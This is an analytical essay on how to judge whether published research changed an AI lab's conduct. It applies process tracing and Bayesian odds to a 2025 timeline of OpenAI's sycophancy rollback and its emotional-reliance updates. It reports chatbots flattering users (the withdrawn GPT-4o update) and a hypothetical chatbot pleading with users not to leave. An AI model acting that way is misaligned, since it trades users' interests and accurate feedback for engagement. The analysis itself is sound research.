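# How to Judge Whether Sociotechnical Research Changed an AI Lab's Behavior

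## What the claim "research changed the lab" means and how evidence bears on it

Sociotechnical research on artificial intelligence is the study of how AI systems in use affect people and institutions, rather than of the model alone. It includes a study of whether lonely people come to rely on a chatbot for comfort, or an audit of how a hiring tool ranks applicants of different races, but not a paper that reports a model's score on a mathematics test. Much of this work concerns the products of AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train large general-purpose models and sell access to them. Many of the researchers hope to change how those companies act.

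When an AI lab changes something, researchers, journalists and the lab itself often credit a particular study. Crediting the study means claiming both that the lab changed and that the research contributed to the change. The first claim is usually easier to establish, and most of the confusion arises because people offer evidence for it as if it also established the second.

### What a lab can change, and what counts as influence

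A lab can change how it trains a model by altering the data the model learns from or the rewards, which are scores that push the model toward some kinds of answer and away from others. It can rewrite its model specification, a published document that describes how the lab wants its models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. It can decide to hold back a release or go ahead with one. It can add a product feature around an unchanged model, such as a reminder to take a break after an hour of conversation. It can also adopt an internal policy, such as a rule against releasing any model until it passes a test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

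Some of these changes are much easier for outsiders to see than others. Anyone can compare two versions of a specification line by line, and a new feature appears on the user's screen. A change in rewards shows up only in the model's behavior, if at all. Outsiders can see that a model was released, but they seldom see the argument over whether to release it. They learn of an internal policy only when the lab describes it, typically in a system card (a document published with a model that reports its tests and safeguards) or a postmortem (a published account of what went wrong in an incident and what the lab will change). These descriptions are self-reports, meaning the lab's own statements about what it changed, why, or how well the change worked.

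A lab can also move away from what the evidence supports. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta began to allow explicit content in romantic role-play with its chatbots after lawsuits had accused another company, Character.ai, of building addictive bots that encouraged self-harm among teenagers. A study has not changed a lab if staff read and discuss it but then do what they would have done anyway.

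A study had influence if it made a difference to what a lab did, when it did it, or the form the change took. This definition is deliberately broad, so it counts a lab that had planned a fix for the autumn but brought it forward to May because of a study. The alternative is parallel reporting, where the study and the change concern the same problem but neither caused the other. Parallel reporting is likely to be common because the lab and the researchers are looking at the same chatbot and the same users. If the chatbot flatters people, support staff may well be reading complaints about it while a university team is recruiting participants. The natural way to tell influence from parallel reporting is the but-for test (would the change have failed to happen had the research not existed?), though it works poorly under overdetermination, where several causes were each enough to produce the change.

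### The chain that influence requires

For a study to influence how a model behaves, five things have to happen in order:

1. A finding exists.
2. Someone at the lab learns of it.
3. It enters a decision.
4. The lab carries out the decision.
5. The model behaves differently.

The list adapts the six-stage ladder used by Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. Each stage builds on the one below it. They analyzed survey responses from 1,129 Canadian social scientists about how far their results had progressed toward use by practitioners. The main barrier was at the bottom of the ladder, between researchers who had transmitted nothing to practitioners and those who had transmitted something.

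Two features of the ladder do not carry over well to AI labs. First, Landry and colleagues measured every stage by asking researchers whether they agreed with statements, for example that their results had influenced practitioners' decisions. This is also self-report, and researchers have an interest in saying yes. Second, the ladder ends when practitioners apply the result. Behavior needs a separate link because training is imprecise, and a lab can act on a finding in good faith and still ship a model that behaves much as before.

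Outsiders see the two ends of this chain far better than the middle. Published findings have public dates, though in-house findings may never surface, and Strauss and colleagues describe companies as increasingly keeping research findings internal. Awareness leaves scattered traces, such as a co-author on the lab's payroll, a talk given at its offices, or an email that the researcher sent and kept. None of these shows that the person who learned of the finding had any say over the model. Outsiders can see almost nothing of the decision itself. A decision record, a dated internal document that states what was decided, by whom and on what evidence, would show it, but labs do not usually publish those.

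Outsiders can see a lab carry out its decision when it changes specifications or features, but not when it changes training data or rewards. Strauss and colleagues list what only the companies hold, which includes most of what an investigator would want: logs of user interactions, reports of safety incidents, the datasets used for fine-tuning (later rounds of training that adjust a model's behavior) and internal test results. Outsiders can observe the model's behavior, at least for as long as the lab keeps the old snapshot available (a fixed, dated version of the model that anyone with access can retest). So an outsider can often show that a study existed and that a model afterwards behaved differently, but has to infer everything in between. One broken link is enough to refute a claim that research influenced the model's behavior, so the chain is more useful for refuting such claims than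 for proving them.

*Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research* (Davies and Nutley, 2015) criticizes accounts of research use that rely too heavily on a single rational decision-maker who starts with a question, looks for information, weighs it and applies it. This is a fair objection to drawing a chain at all, because real organizations rarely work so neatly. An idea can circulate in a company for two years and change what its engineers notice without coming up in any particular meeting. The chain suits claims of the form "this study led to this change", but it will miss slower influence, and failing to find the decision link is weaker evidence against influence of that kind.

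### How research reaches product teams

The best available account of the middle links is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 empirical studies of people working in industry on "responsible AI", an umbrella term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. According to the review, research often reaches practitioners as something they can use. Practitioners credited Google's People + AI Guidebook, a set of design guidelines, with revealing risks to customers that they had overlooked. Before 2022, most practitioners were unfamiliar with software toolkits for testing fairness, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, but teams have been adopting and adapting them since 2023. These examples all originated at technology companies.

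Research also reaches companies through people, though later and less directly. Companies bring in clinicians, policy specialists and other outside experts, and they consult end users. But users' input mostly passes through intermediaries such as user-experience researchers and arrives after the core features are final, so it helps catch problems but seldom shapes the design. Outside findings plausibly reach companies in the same way. If so, a claim that an outside study prompted a late fix is initially more credible than a claim that it reshaped how a model was built.

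Many findings never reach a decision. More than 120 of the 161 reviewed papers mention that companies put responsible-AI work behind other development, and more than 100 describe the available tools and guidelines as too abstract for practical use. Attempts to bring domain experts into model evaluation have failed because of budgets and mismatched timelines, even where the internal team wanted the experts. A finding can also influence a decision and then be applied badly. In one reviewed study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

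The review's list of other causes is just as useful. Practitioners reported that their companies invested in this work because of existing or expected regulation, because customers asked for it, or because something had gone wrong in public. One early study found that staff were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of actively looking for bias. Any of these pressures can lead a company to make the change a study recommends, even if the study had no influence.

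It is uncertain how much of this holds for the labs. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the papers, and only two papers ran controlled experiments, so the literature mostly records what practitioners said about their own workplaces. Most of it concerns older predictive systems. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind because the pace and stakes there may produce different dynamics. Competition may leave the labs no time for outside studies, or they may absorb research faster than a bank does because their staff keep up with new papers.

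### Three ways of using a study

Even when a lab clearly uses research, it can do so in quite different ways. The classic treatment, Weiss's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), grew out of long work with the United States government and describes seven models of research use. Later writers usually distinguish three kinds of use, instrumental, conceptual and symbolic, and several of Weiss's models map onto these. For the conceptual and symbolic categories, Landry and colleagues cite her contemporaries Pelz and then Beyer and Trice.

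When people say that research changed a lab, they mean instrumental use, in which a study leads someone to make a decision they would not have made otherwise. The industry review gives modest examples, in which data scientists and product managers rewrote AI fairness checklists to suit their products and built them into their ordinary workflow. The equivalent at an AI lab would be a team that reads a study of emotional reliance (a user's dependence on a chatbot for emotional support to a degree that may harm them) and adds the study's measure to the tests a model must pass before release.

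Conceptual use changes how people see a problem. Conaway quotes Weiss's remark that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", and thinks this is far more common than instrumental use. One researcher interviewed the same 26 AI practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a broad shift toward treating AI ethics as an important issue. Research may have contributed to that shift, but the credit is hard to assign because practitioners in Britain and the United States often attributed their awareness to company policy and public discussion, and Europeans to regulation. Scholars also disagree about what conceptual use is. Landry and colleagues define it as new ideas that do not change decisions, so it would not count as influence in the sense used here. Weiss held that social science concepts permeate policymaking over time, which would count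 as influence even though nobody could trace it to a single study.

In symbolic use, someone cites research to justify a position they already hold. Two studies in the industry review describe organizations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did little about the underlying harm. A lab would be doing the same if it limited a feature to save computing costs, then cited a study on user well-being when it announced the limit. The citation would be accurate even though the study had no influence on the decision. From outside, this looks the same as instrumental use because both produce a citation.

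Weiss doubted that instrumental use was common. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* reproduces passages from her article listing the conditions that must coincide for a commissioned study to settle a decision. People with authority must face a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information, and the research must supply that information in terms that fit the choice. The findings must be clear-cut, arrive while the decision-makers are wrestling with the issue, and not run against strong political interests. Weiss wrote that studies do sometimes affect decisions directly, but usually low-level and narrow ones, and that most "come and go without leaving any discernible mark". She was writing about government agencies in the 1970s. AI labs employ far more researchers than a welfare department did, which ought to make direct use more likely, but their commercial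 interests may hinder it.

### Outside, co-authored and in-house research

Who did the research affects which links are in doubt. With an outside study, every link after the finding is open to question. A study co-authored by a lab employee establishes only that this employee knew of the finding. With in-house research, the lab's awareness can almost be assumed and the route to a decision is short, but the finding may stay private, in which case the entire account of how it changed the model is self-reported.

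The categories overlap, and one way to handle this is to split each paper among institutions by share of authors, as Strauss and colleagues do. A paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. The industry review described above would count as five-ninths Microsoft's, since five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research. The method measures authorship, which is weak evidence of access to decisions. A famous co-author may have no contact with the team that sets the rewards, even when a junior co-author sits on it.

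Their counts also point to a topic on which published research comes almost entirely from outside the labs. Out of 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. Only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones dealt with matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial settings or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They conclude that work on ethics and bias now comes only from academics. They sorted the papers with keyword searches and an OpenAI model, o3-mini, so the percentages are approximate. If published research led a lab to change how its model treats different social groups, that research probably came from a university. But a lab may have studied a subject without publishing anything on it, so its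 own unpublished research could also explain the change.

### Process tracing and its four tests

Social scientists use process tracing to work out what caused a single event. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) describes the method as assessing rival explanations of a case against the evidence the investigator uncovers. Much of the field sorts that evidence with four tests that go back to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. The tests differ in whether a hypothesis must pass them to survive, and in whether passing is enough to accept it.

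Suppose that in March a university team publishes a study showing that a lab's chatbot encourages emotional reliance by pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye. In June the lab releases an update, and the chatbot stops pleading. Did the study influence the lab?

The study came out three months before the update, which is only weak evidence that it influenced the lab, because the timing could also be a coincidence.

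A hoop test checks a condition that must hold if the hypothesis is true. For the claim that research changed the lab, one such condition is that someone at the lab could have learned of the finding before the lab decided on the change. If the lab fixed the design of the update in January, before the study came out, and nobody there had seen a draft, the claim is false. Passing the test is only weak evidence for the claim, since almost any earlier paper on the subject would pass too.

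A smoking gun, by contrast, counts for much more when found than when missing. A decision record from April that gives the study as the reason for the change would strongly support the claim. Not finding one would barely weaken it, because outsiders would not expect to see such a record whether or not the study caused the change.

A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. An example would be records showing that the team considered removing the pleading in February, rejected the idea because it would shorten conversations, and reversed itself in April after reading the study, with no new complaints or press coverage in between. Such evidence is rare, and investigators more often approximate it by combining several weaker tests.

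Whether a clue counts as a smoking gun or a straw in the wind depends a good deal on what the investigator assumes, and Fairfield and Charman would drop the labels. They argue that evidence always confirms to some degree, and that investigators should ask how much. In one published example of a smoking gun that they discuss, the evidence had a probability of 0.2 if the hypothesis was true and 0.05 if it was false. The evidence was therefore four times as probable under the hypothesis, which they call salient but well short of decisive.

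### Putting the evidence in odds

The alternative they propose is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In its odds form it needs nothing beyond multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × likelihood ratio × …

The prior odds measure how plausible influence was before anyone looked at the evidence in the case. Each likelihood ratio measures how much more probable one piece of evidence is if the research influenced the lab than if it did not. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally likely either way and should not change anyone's view. A ratio below 1 counts against influence. To estimate a ratio, one imagines that the study influenced the lab, asks how surprising the evidence would be, and then does the same imagining that it did not. Program evaluators also use this approach. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016), in *Process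 Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, use it to test contribution claims, which are claims, like "research changed the lab," that an intervention helped to bring about an outcome.

Three of the rules that Fairfield and Charman lay down matter a great deal for labs.

The investigator should compare influence with specific rival explanations rather than with a vague "no influence". If police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene, it is strong evidence against A when the alternative culprit is a stranger, but much weaker when the alternative is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. In the invented case, the lab may have acted because its own staff found the pleading in user logs, or because a regulator had asked questions. A lab whose staff had been working on the problem for months would quite likely mention an outside study of it in the announcement, while a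 lab under pressure from a regulator might not. The same citation therefore has a different likelihood ratio against each rival.

Testimony should be treated as "this source stated X", never simply as X. In one example, a presidential adviser explains that a pension reform passed because the president appealed to the public. The adviser would say this if it were true, but might well say the same if the reform passed because the president's chief of staff had bribed the legislators. Similarly, when a lab writes that outside research informed its update, the evidence is that the lab wrote this, and its incentives affect how likely it was to do so whether or not the research had that effect.

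And each new piece of evidence needs weighing in the light of the pieces already counted, because two sources may be repeating one another.

### A worked example

Here is the arithmetic for the invented case. Every figure in it is illustrative; none comes from data about a real lab.

Weiss thought single studies rarely move decisions, so we can start with prior odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A study that influenced the change must have come before it, but a study with no influence could easily have come first too, since people were studying such chatbots all year. If we put that chance at 80%, the likelihood ratio for the timing is 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25.

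Next, tests show that the chatbot has stopped doing the specific thing the study measured but still has other habits that encourage long conversations. So specific a change might have a 60% chance if the study influenced the lab and a 30% chance if it didn't, a ratio of 2. Then the lab's announcement cites the study as a reason. Perhaps half of labs that acted on a study would say so, and one in ten would cite it for a change they were making anyway, a ratio of 5. Finally, an insider who took part in the decision, has left the company, and gains nothing from the story describes firsthand how the study changed the outcome. That testimony might be ten times as probable if the study influenced the lab as if it didn't.

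| Evidence added (all figures illustrative) | Likelihood ratio | Odds of influence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | none | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| Timing | 1.25 | 0.31 to 1 | about 24% |
| Specific measured change | 2 | 0.63 to 1 | about 38% |
| Explicit citation | 5 | 3.1 to 1 | about 76% |
| Independent insider | 10 | 31 to 1 | about 97% |

A probability equals the odds divided by the odds plus one. Timing and measured change are the easiest evidence for an outsider to collect, but together they leave influence less likely than not. Adding the citation makes influence more likely than not, and adding the insider's account makes it hard to reject.

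Suppose the insider is instead an employee in another department who read in the company's blog post that the study prompted the update, and who repeats this to a reporter. The blog post is already in the table, and given the post, this employee would say the same thing whether or not the study had influence. If the chance is 80% in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 76%. Treating the remark as independent testimony, with a ratio of 10, would wrongly raise the probability to 97%. Fairfield and Charman discuss the same problem with an informant who tells a story that a newspaper had printed seven months earlier, and who may simply have read it there. A news report that paraphrases the lab's announcement also adds no new evidence.

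### How far to trust the numbers

The individual numbers can't be trusted very far. Fairfield and Charman, who favor the method, concede that assigning numbers to qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". To address part of the problem, they measure ratios on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, as engineers do with loudness. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels. The timing evidence in the table comes to about 1 decibel, roughly the smallest difference in belief that anyone can hope to quantify. All four pieces of evidence together multiply to 125, or about 21 decibels. Fairfield and Charman suggest 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, for evidence that decisively favors one explanation over another. By that standard even the full table falls short, so the 97% does not settle the question.

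The conclusion also depends on the reader's starting point. A reader who thinks labs follow outside research closely might begin at even odds and reach about 93% after the citation, while a skeptic who begins at 5% would reach only 40%. Adding the independent insider brings them to 99% and 87%, which is close enough for most purposes. Weak evidence would leave both readers close to where they started. For this reason, Fairfield and Charman offer the option of reporting only the likelihood ratios and letting readers apply their own priors.

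Whatever numbers are chosen, the rule works cleanly only when the rival explanations exclude each other and cover everything that could have happened. But influence comes in degrees, and a lab may act on a study and a lawsuit at once. The investigator can divide the possibilities more finely (mostly the study, both about equally, mostly the lawsuit), but then has to decide where "mostly" begins. If a new explanation comes to light later, such as an internal test that nobody outside the lab knew about, the investigator has to reassign the priors and start again. This will happen often with AI labs because so much of the record is private.

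Other methodologists have doubted whether the formal version is worth the effort. Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021) replied with a much more favorable view in *Understanding Bayesianism*, though all three had a stake in the method. For judging labs, it is probably worth the effort mainly because it shows where two people disagree. Suppose they accept every row of the table except the citation, which one rates at 5 and the other at 2. After that row, the first person is at 76% and the second at 56%, and both know they need to find out how often this lab cites outside studies for changes it had already decided to make.

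## Timing: what the order of events can and cannot show

A study can have influenced a lab's decision only if someone at the lab knew of it before the lab decided. Passing this hoop test proves little, because any complaint, newspaper story or lawsuit the lab knew of by then could also have caused the decision.

Even this modest test is hard to apply because the two dates it requires are usually private. People use public dates instead, and often choose the wrong ones.

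### The dates that people confuse

A study and a change in a lab's behavior have at least eight dates between them:

1. The researchers start the study.
2. They may privately tell the lab what they found, as Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies whose face-analysis software they audited in *Gender Shades* (2018).
3. They post a preprint, a version of the paper that has not yet been through peer review.
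4. The press covers it.
5. The lab decides to change something.
6. It starts training a model that includes the change.
7. It releases the model.
8. It announces what it did.

The hoop test compares the date when someone with a say in the decision learned of the finding with the date when the lab decided. Outsiders typically know only the dates of the preprint and the release. The lab may have seen a draft long before the preprint, and it must have decided before the release, possibly many months before. So even when the preprint precedes the release, the lab may have decided either before or after learning of the finding.

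Comparing the wrong pair of dates can make research seem to have had an effect when it had none. If a lab decides on a change in January, trains the model in February and releases it in June, a preprint from March appears to have produced a response within three months. The wrong pair can also hide a real effect. If researchers warn a lab in December, the lab fixes the problem in January and the preprint appears in February, the lab seems to have acted first. Announcement dates can also mislead. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, and described the update on October 27. Anyone who dates the change by the announcement will count events from those 24 days as possible causes.

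### The coincidence problem

Suppose the dates are right and a study did reach the lab before the change. How strongly this suggests influence depends on how often such studies appear. Let r be the number of relevant studies a month. We want the chance that at least one appeared in the k months before a change that none of them influenced.

Divide the k months into n slices, each so short that it can hold one study at most. A slice contains a study with probability rk/n and is empty with probability 1 − rk/n. If studies appear independently of one another, the chance that every slice is empty is (1 − rk/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−rk), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one study is therefore

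1 − e^(−rk)

If research influenced the lab, and the lab reacts within k months, a study must have appeared in the k months before the change. The likelihood ratio for timing is therefore 1 divided by the chance that a study would have appeared in that window even if research had no influence. For a three-month window, the ratio is as follows.

| How often relevant studies appear | Chance of at least one in three months by coincidence | Likelihood ratio |
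|---|---|---|
| Two a month | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| One a month | 95% | 1.05 |
| One every two months | 78% | 1.3 |
| One every six months | 39% | 2.5 |
| One every two years | 12% | 8.5 |

If a field produces two studies a month, someone who saw a 20% chance that research changed a lab's behavior will still be at 20% after learning that a study came before the change. If it produces one every six months, the estimate rises to about 39%. The invented case in the previous section put the chance of coincidence at 80%, which corresponds to roughly one study every two months. Timing can matter a lot in a neglected field, such as how a chatbot treats speakers of a minority dialect, where two years may pass between studies.

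The calculation is easy to abuse. An investigator who finds no study in the previous three months may look back six, then twelve, and each extension raises the chance of finding one. The investigator can also lower r after the fact by counting only large trials of this chatbot as relevant, even though a small survey would have counted if it had come first. Investigators should fix both the window and the definition of relevance before they look at the dates.

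The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A scandal can prompt a burst of studies and push the lab to make changes at the same time. Studies will then be more frequent just before a change than their yearly average suggests, and the true ratio will be lower than the one in the table.

For emotional reliance on chatbots in 2025, r was probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (April 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks and encouraged 89 of them to use tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for social and emotional conversation. In that group, perceived attachment to AI rose by about 33 percentage points. If OpenAI had changed ChatGPT in May, the timing would have been as consistent with influence from this study as from the much better-known pair of studies that OpenAI had helped write a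 few weeks earlier.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published those two studies on March 21, 2025. One analyzed how people were already using ChatGPT, and the other was an experiment.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied existing use by running automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them. Each classifier prompted a language model to look for one sign of emotional involvement, such as a pet name or a user seeking support. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They also collected 4,076 survey responses and tracked about 6,000 of the power users over three months.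 Most of these 6,000 rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number in the top tenth triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Some users' conversations grew more emotional over time, but the researchers could not tell whether the model or something in the users' lives was responsible.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, a randomized trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic, which made nine groups with about 109 finishers each. They measured loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot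 and problematic use of it.

Phang and colleagues report that participants ended the month less lonely on average but socializing less, and that those who used ChatGPT longest were lonelier, socialized less, and became more dependent on it. In their revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of any assigned condition, but worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more. Because participants chose their own hours, the trial can't show whether heavy use made people dependent or whether people prone to dependence used it heavily. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it also can't show how their loneliness would have changed without a chatbot. Phang told Platformer, in *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, that these were correlations from a preliminary study.

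There is no clear date when OpenAI learned of the findings, as there might be for a study by outsiders, because four OpenAI employees co-wrote both papers and could see results as they came in. OpenAI collected 398,707 conversations for a first run of the classifiers in October and November 2024, and the survey went out in mid-November. The classifiers drew partly on material from OpenAI's red teaming of GPT-4o, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior from a model, so OpenAI knew something about emotional use before the studies. The public learned of the findings only on March 21.

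The two papers therefore pass the hoop test for almost any change that OpenAI made in 2025, so passing is even weaker evidence of influence than usual. Worry inside the company about emotional reliance could have led OpenAI both to commission the research and, later, to retrain the model. The research would then have preceded the retraining without contributing to it.

### What happened in 2025

| Date | Event |
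|---|---|
| March 21 | OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab publish their studies. |
| April 25 | OpenAI releases an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users complain that it flatters them. |
| April 28 | OpenAI begins to roll the update back. |
| August 7 | OpenAI launches GPT-5. |
| August 26 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sue OpenAI. |
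| October 3 | OpenAI updates GPT-5 to respond better to distress and emotional reliance. |
| October 27 | OpenAI describes the October 3 update. |

One can tell three stories about the October update, and every date in the table fits each of them.

In one story, OpenAI learned from the March studies that a small group of users was heavily dependent, its staff turned the finding into tests and training data, and the work produced results first in GPT-5 and then in October. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI posted on August 26, fits this story because it claims that GPT-5 had already made progress on emotional reliance.

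Another possible explanation is that the April backlash led OpenAI to work on emotional reliance. Users and journalists ridiculed a model that praised everything, and OpenAI had to withdraw it publicly. On this account, the embarrassment prompted the company to look for related problems, and emotional reliance was an obvious one. The same August post lists it next to sycophancy among the areas OpenAI was working on.

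The third explanation is that the lawsuit caused the change. OpenAI published the post on the day the Raines sued. It did not name them, but wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to speak sooner than planned. The October update followed 38 days later.

The order of events fits all three explanations about equally well, so it gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 between any two of them. The order would also be the same if two or all three of the causes had worked together.

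The length of the gaps doesn't help much either. The April rollback began 38 days after the March studies, and the October update came 38 days after the lawsuit. The 38-day gap is no reason to credit the studies with the rollback, because OpenAI was withdrawing a three-day-old update that users were complaining about. The October update came more than six months after the studies. Even in a field that produced only one study every six months, a study would fall within a window that long by chance about 66% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.5.

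A smaller example shows how easily events can fall in an order that suggests influence. In its March column, Platformer suggested that chatbot companies borrow an idea from social networks and nudge users who had been in the app for several hours. By August 26, OpenAI said that ChatGPT nudged people to take a break during very long sessions. These dates are consistent with the column having changed ChatGPT, but equally consistent with OpenAI and Platformer having independently noticed the same feature on social networks.

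### When timing does carry weight

The order of events is more useful when we know something about how long the change takes to make. Going back to an earlier version of a model is quick, which is how OpenAI could begin withdrawing the April update within three days. Retraining a model on new examples and testing it is slower. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the October 27 post, describes more than 170 clinicians contributing "over the last few months" by writing ideal responses, rating the model's answers and advising on the approach. If that is accurate, 38 days is probably too short for the lawsuit to have started the work.

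The system card published at GPT-5's launch is better evidence for this than OpenAI's recollection in October. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the launch card already mentioned continuing work on mental and emotional distress. The launch card predates the lawsuit, so the remark cannot be a response to it. The lawsuit may still have sped up or widened the work, and either would count as influence in the sense used here.

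If a lab ships a retrained model one week after a preprint appears, the preprint's publication did not cause the retraining. The lab may have seen a draft, which an investigator can ask the researchers about. Otherwise the work was already under way.

A long record of ignored findings is also evidence. Suppose two studies of some harm appeared each month for two years, and a lab acted on none of the 48. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate the chance of something that has never yet happened, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. This gives a 1 in 50, or 2%, chance that the next study leads the lab to act. If the lab then acts a month after facing its first lawsuit over the harm, the lawsuit is a much more likely trigger than the 49th study. But the rule treats all studies as alike, and the 49th may have been far more convincing than the rest.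 Even if the lawsuit forced the lab to look for a remedy, the lab may well have found it in the 48 papers it had ignored.

Timing is most useful as evidence when researchers warned the lab privately on a known date. Suppose researchers email an unpublished finding to a lab on June 1, get an acknowledgment, and publish on July 1. The lab fixes the problem in mid-June, before any press coverage of the finding could have prompted it. If the lab makes changes of that kind about once a year anyway, the chance of one happening in June by coincidence is 1 − e^(−1/12), or about 8%. If a lab that took the warning seriously had a 50% chance of acting within the month, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.08, a little over 6. These figures are invented, but the 2025 chronology for the OpenAI and MIT studies can support only a much smaller ratio.

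A warning emailed by the researchers does not rule out other causes for the lab's change. The lab's own monitoring might have caught the problem in the same fortnight, or a customer might have complained. But if the researchers kept the email, the investigator has a start date that doesn't depend on the lab's memory.

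## Explicit citation in postmortems, specifications and system cards

Labs sometimes cite research when they explain a change in writing. These citations are often the only evidence outsiders can get about whether anyone at the lab knew of a finding and used it in a decision. The strength of that evidence depends on the lab's exact wording and on whether it would have written the same thing if the study had made no difference.

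### Five kinds of credit

In the invented case from earlier, a chatbot stops pleading with departing users three months after a university team's study of that behavior. The table lists five things the lab might write in its announcement, from the strongest evidence of influence to the weakest.

| What the lab writes (all figures illustrative) | Chance if the study had influence | Chance if it had none | Likelihood ratio | Probability of influence, starting from 20% |
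|---|---|---|---|---|
| It names the study and the change it made because of it | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% |
| It names the study as background | 14% | 7% | 2 | 33% |
| It uses the study's distinctive terms, categories or test items without naming it | 8% | 5% | 1.6 | 29% |
| It thanks unnamed experts | 10% | 18% | 0.56 | 12% |
| It mentions none of these | 18% | 60% | 0.3 | 7% |

Each announcement goes only in the highest row it qualifies for, so each of the two columns of probabilities adds up to 100%. If naming the study raises the probability that it had influence, not naming it must lower that probability, so an announcement that thanks unnamed experts is slight evidence against this particular study's influence.

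A document that names a study and the change it led to is strong evidence of influence, partly because the researchers know what they recommended and employees know what happened, so either could contradict a false account. But the citation may be symbolic, added by someone who wanted a respectable reason for a change the lab had already made because of complaints. Citations added this late usually lack detail, so the evidence is stronger if the lab also explains what it had planned before it read the study, or which of the study's recommendations it rejected.

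A background citation might read "Researchers have found that some chatbots plead with users who try to leave," followed by a description of the lab's new tests. It proves that someone who helped write the document knew of the study by the time the document was published. That person may have compiled the references after the engineers had finished. Readers easily mistake such a citation for the reason the lab added the tests because the two sentences are next to each other.

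Credit to unnamed experts is almost impossible to check. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the entry for the October 3, 2025 update to GPT-5 describes the changes as "guided by mental health experts". Nobody outside the lab can tell who the experts were or what they recommended. OpenAI described the clinicians' work only later, in its October 27 post. Such credit can also hide a study's influence, because a clinician might have passed on its findings without telling the lab where they came from.

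How strongly a missing citation counts against a study's influence depends on the kind of document. A model specification consists mostly of instructions to the model, so a lab would probably leave a study out even if it had shaped much of the text. The citation is about as likely to be missing whether or not the study had influence, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. A postmortem is supposed to explain causes, so leaving a study out of one is stronger evidence that the study had no influence.

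### The GPT-4o postmortem

OpenAI published two accounts of the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed its focus on short-term feedback and thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this." The fuller postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2. Neither cites an outside study.

In 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al.) had already traced the behavior partly to the human preferences that labs use in training. OpenAI's explanation is similar. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The similarity doesn't show that OpenAI got the idea from the paper, because its engineers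 could have reached the same conclusion from their own reward data after the incident.

OpenAI knew about the problem before the launch. It wrote that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and that its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The February 2025 version of the specification asked the model to be "a firm sounding board" rather than a source of praise, which The Decoder, a technology news site, described as a response to criticism. That criticism, perhaps including published research, may well have influenced the specification.

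According to its postmortem, OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so research on the problem had not produced a test that a model had to pass before release. Its other tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' reaction. The company also had internal research on emotional reliance and mirroring (roughly, a model echoing the user), but wrote that these efforts "haven't yet become part of the deployment process." It had published its studies with the MIT Media Lab in March, but even research by its own employees was not used in the launch tests.

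After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. The timing suggests that the incident triggered the change. Research on sycophancy had been public for more than a year without leading OpenAI to test for it before each launch, and OpenAI announced the tests within days of a public failure.

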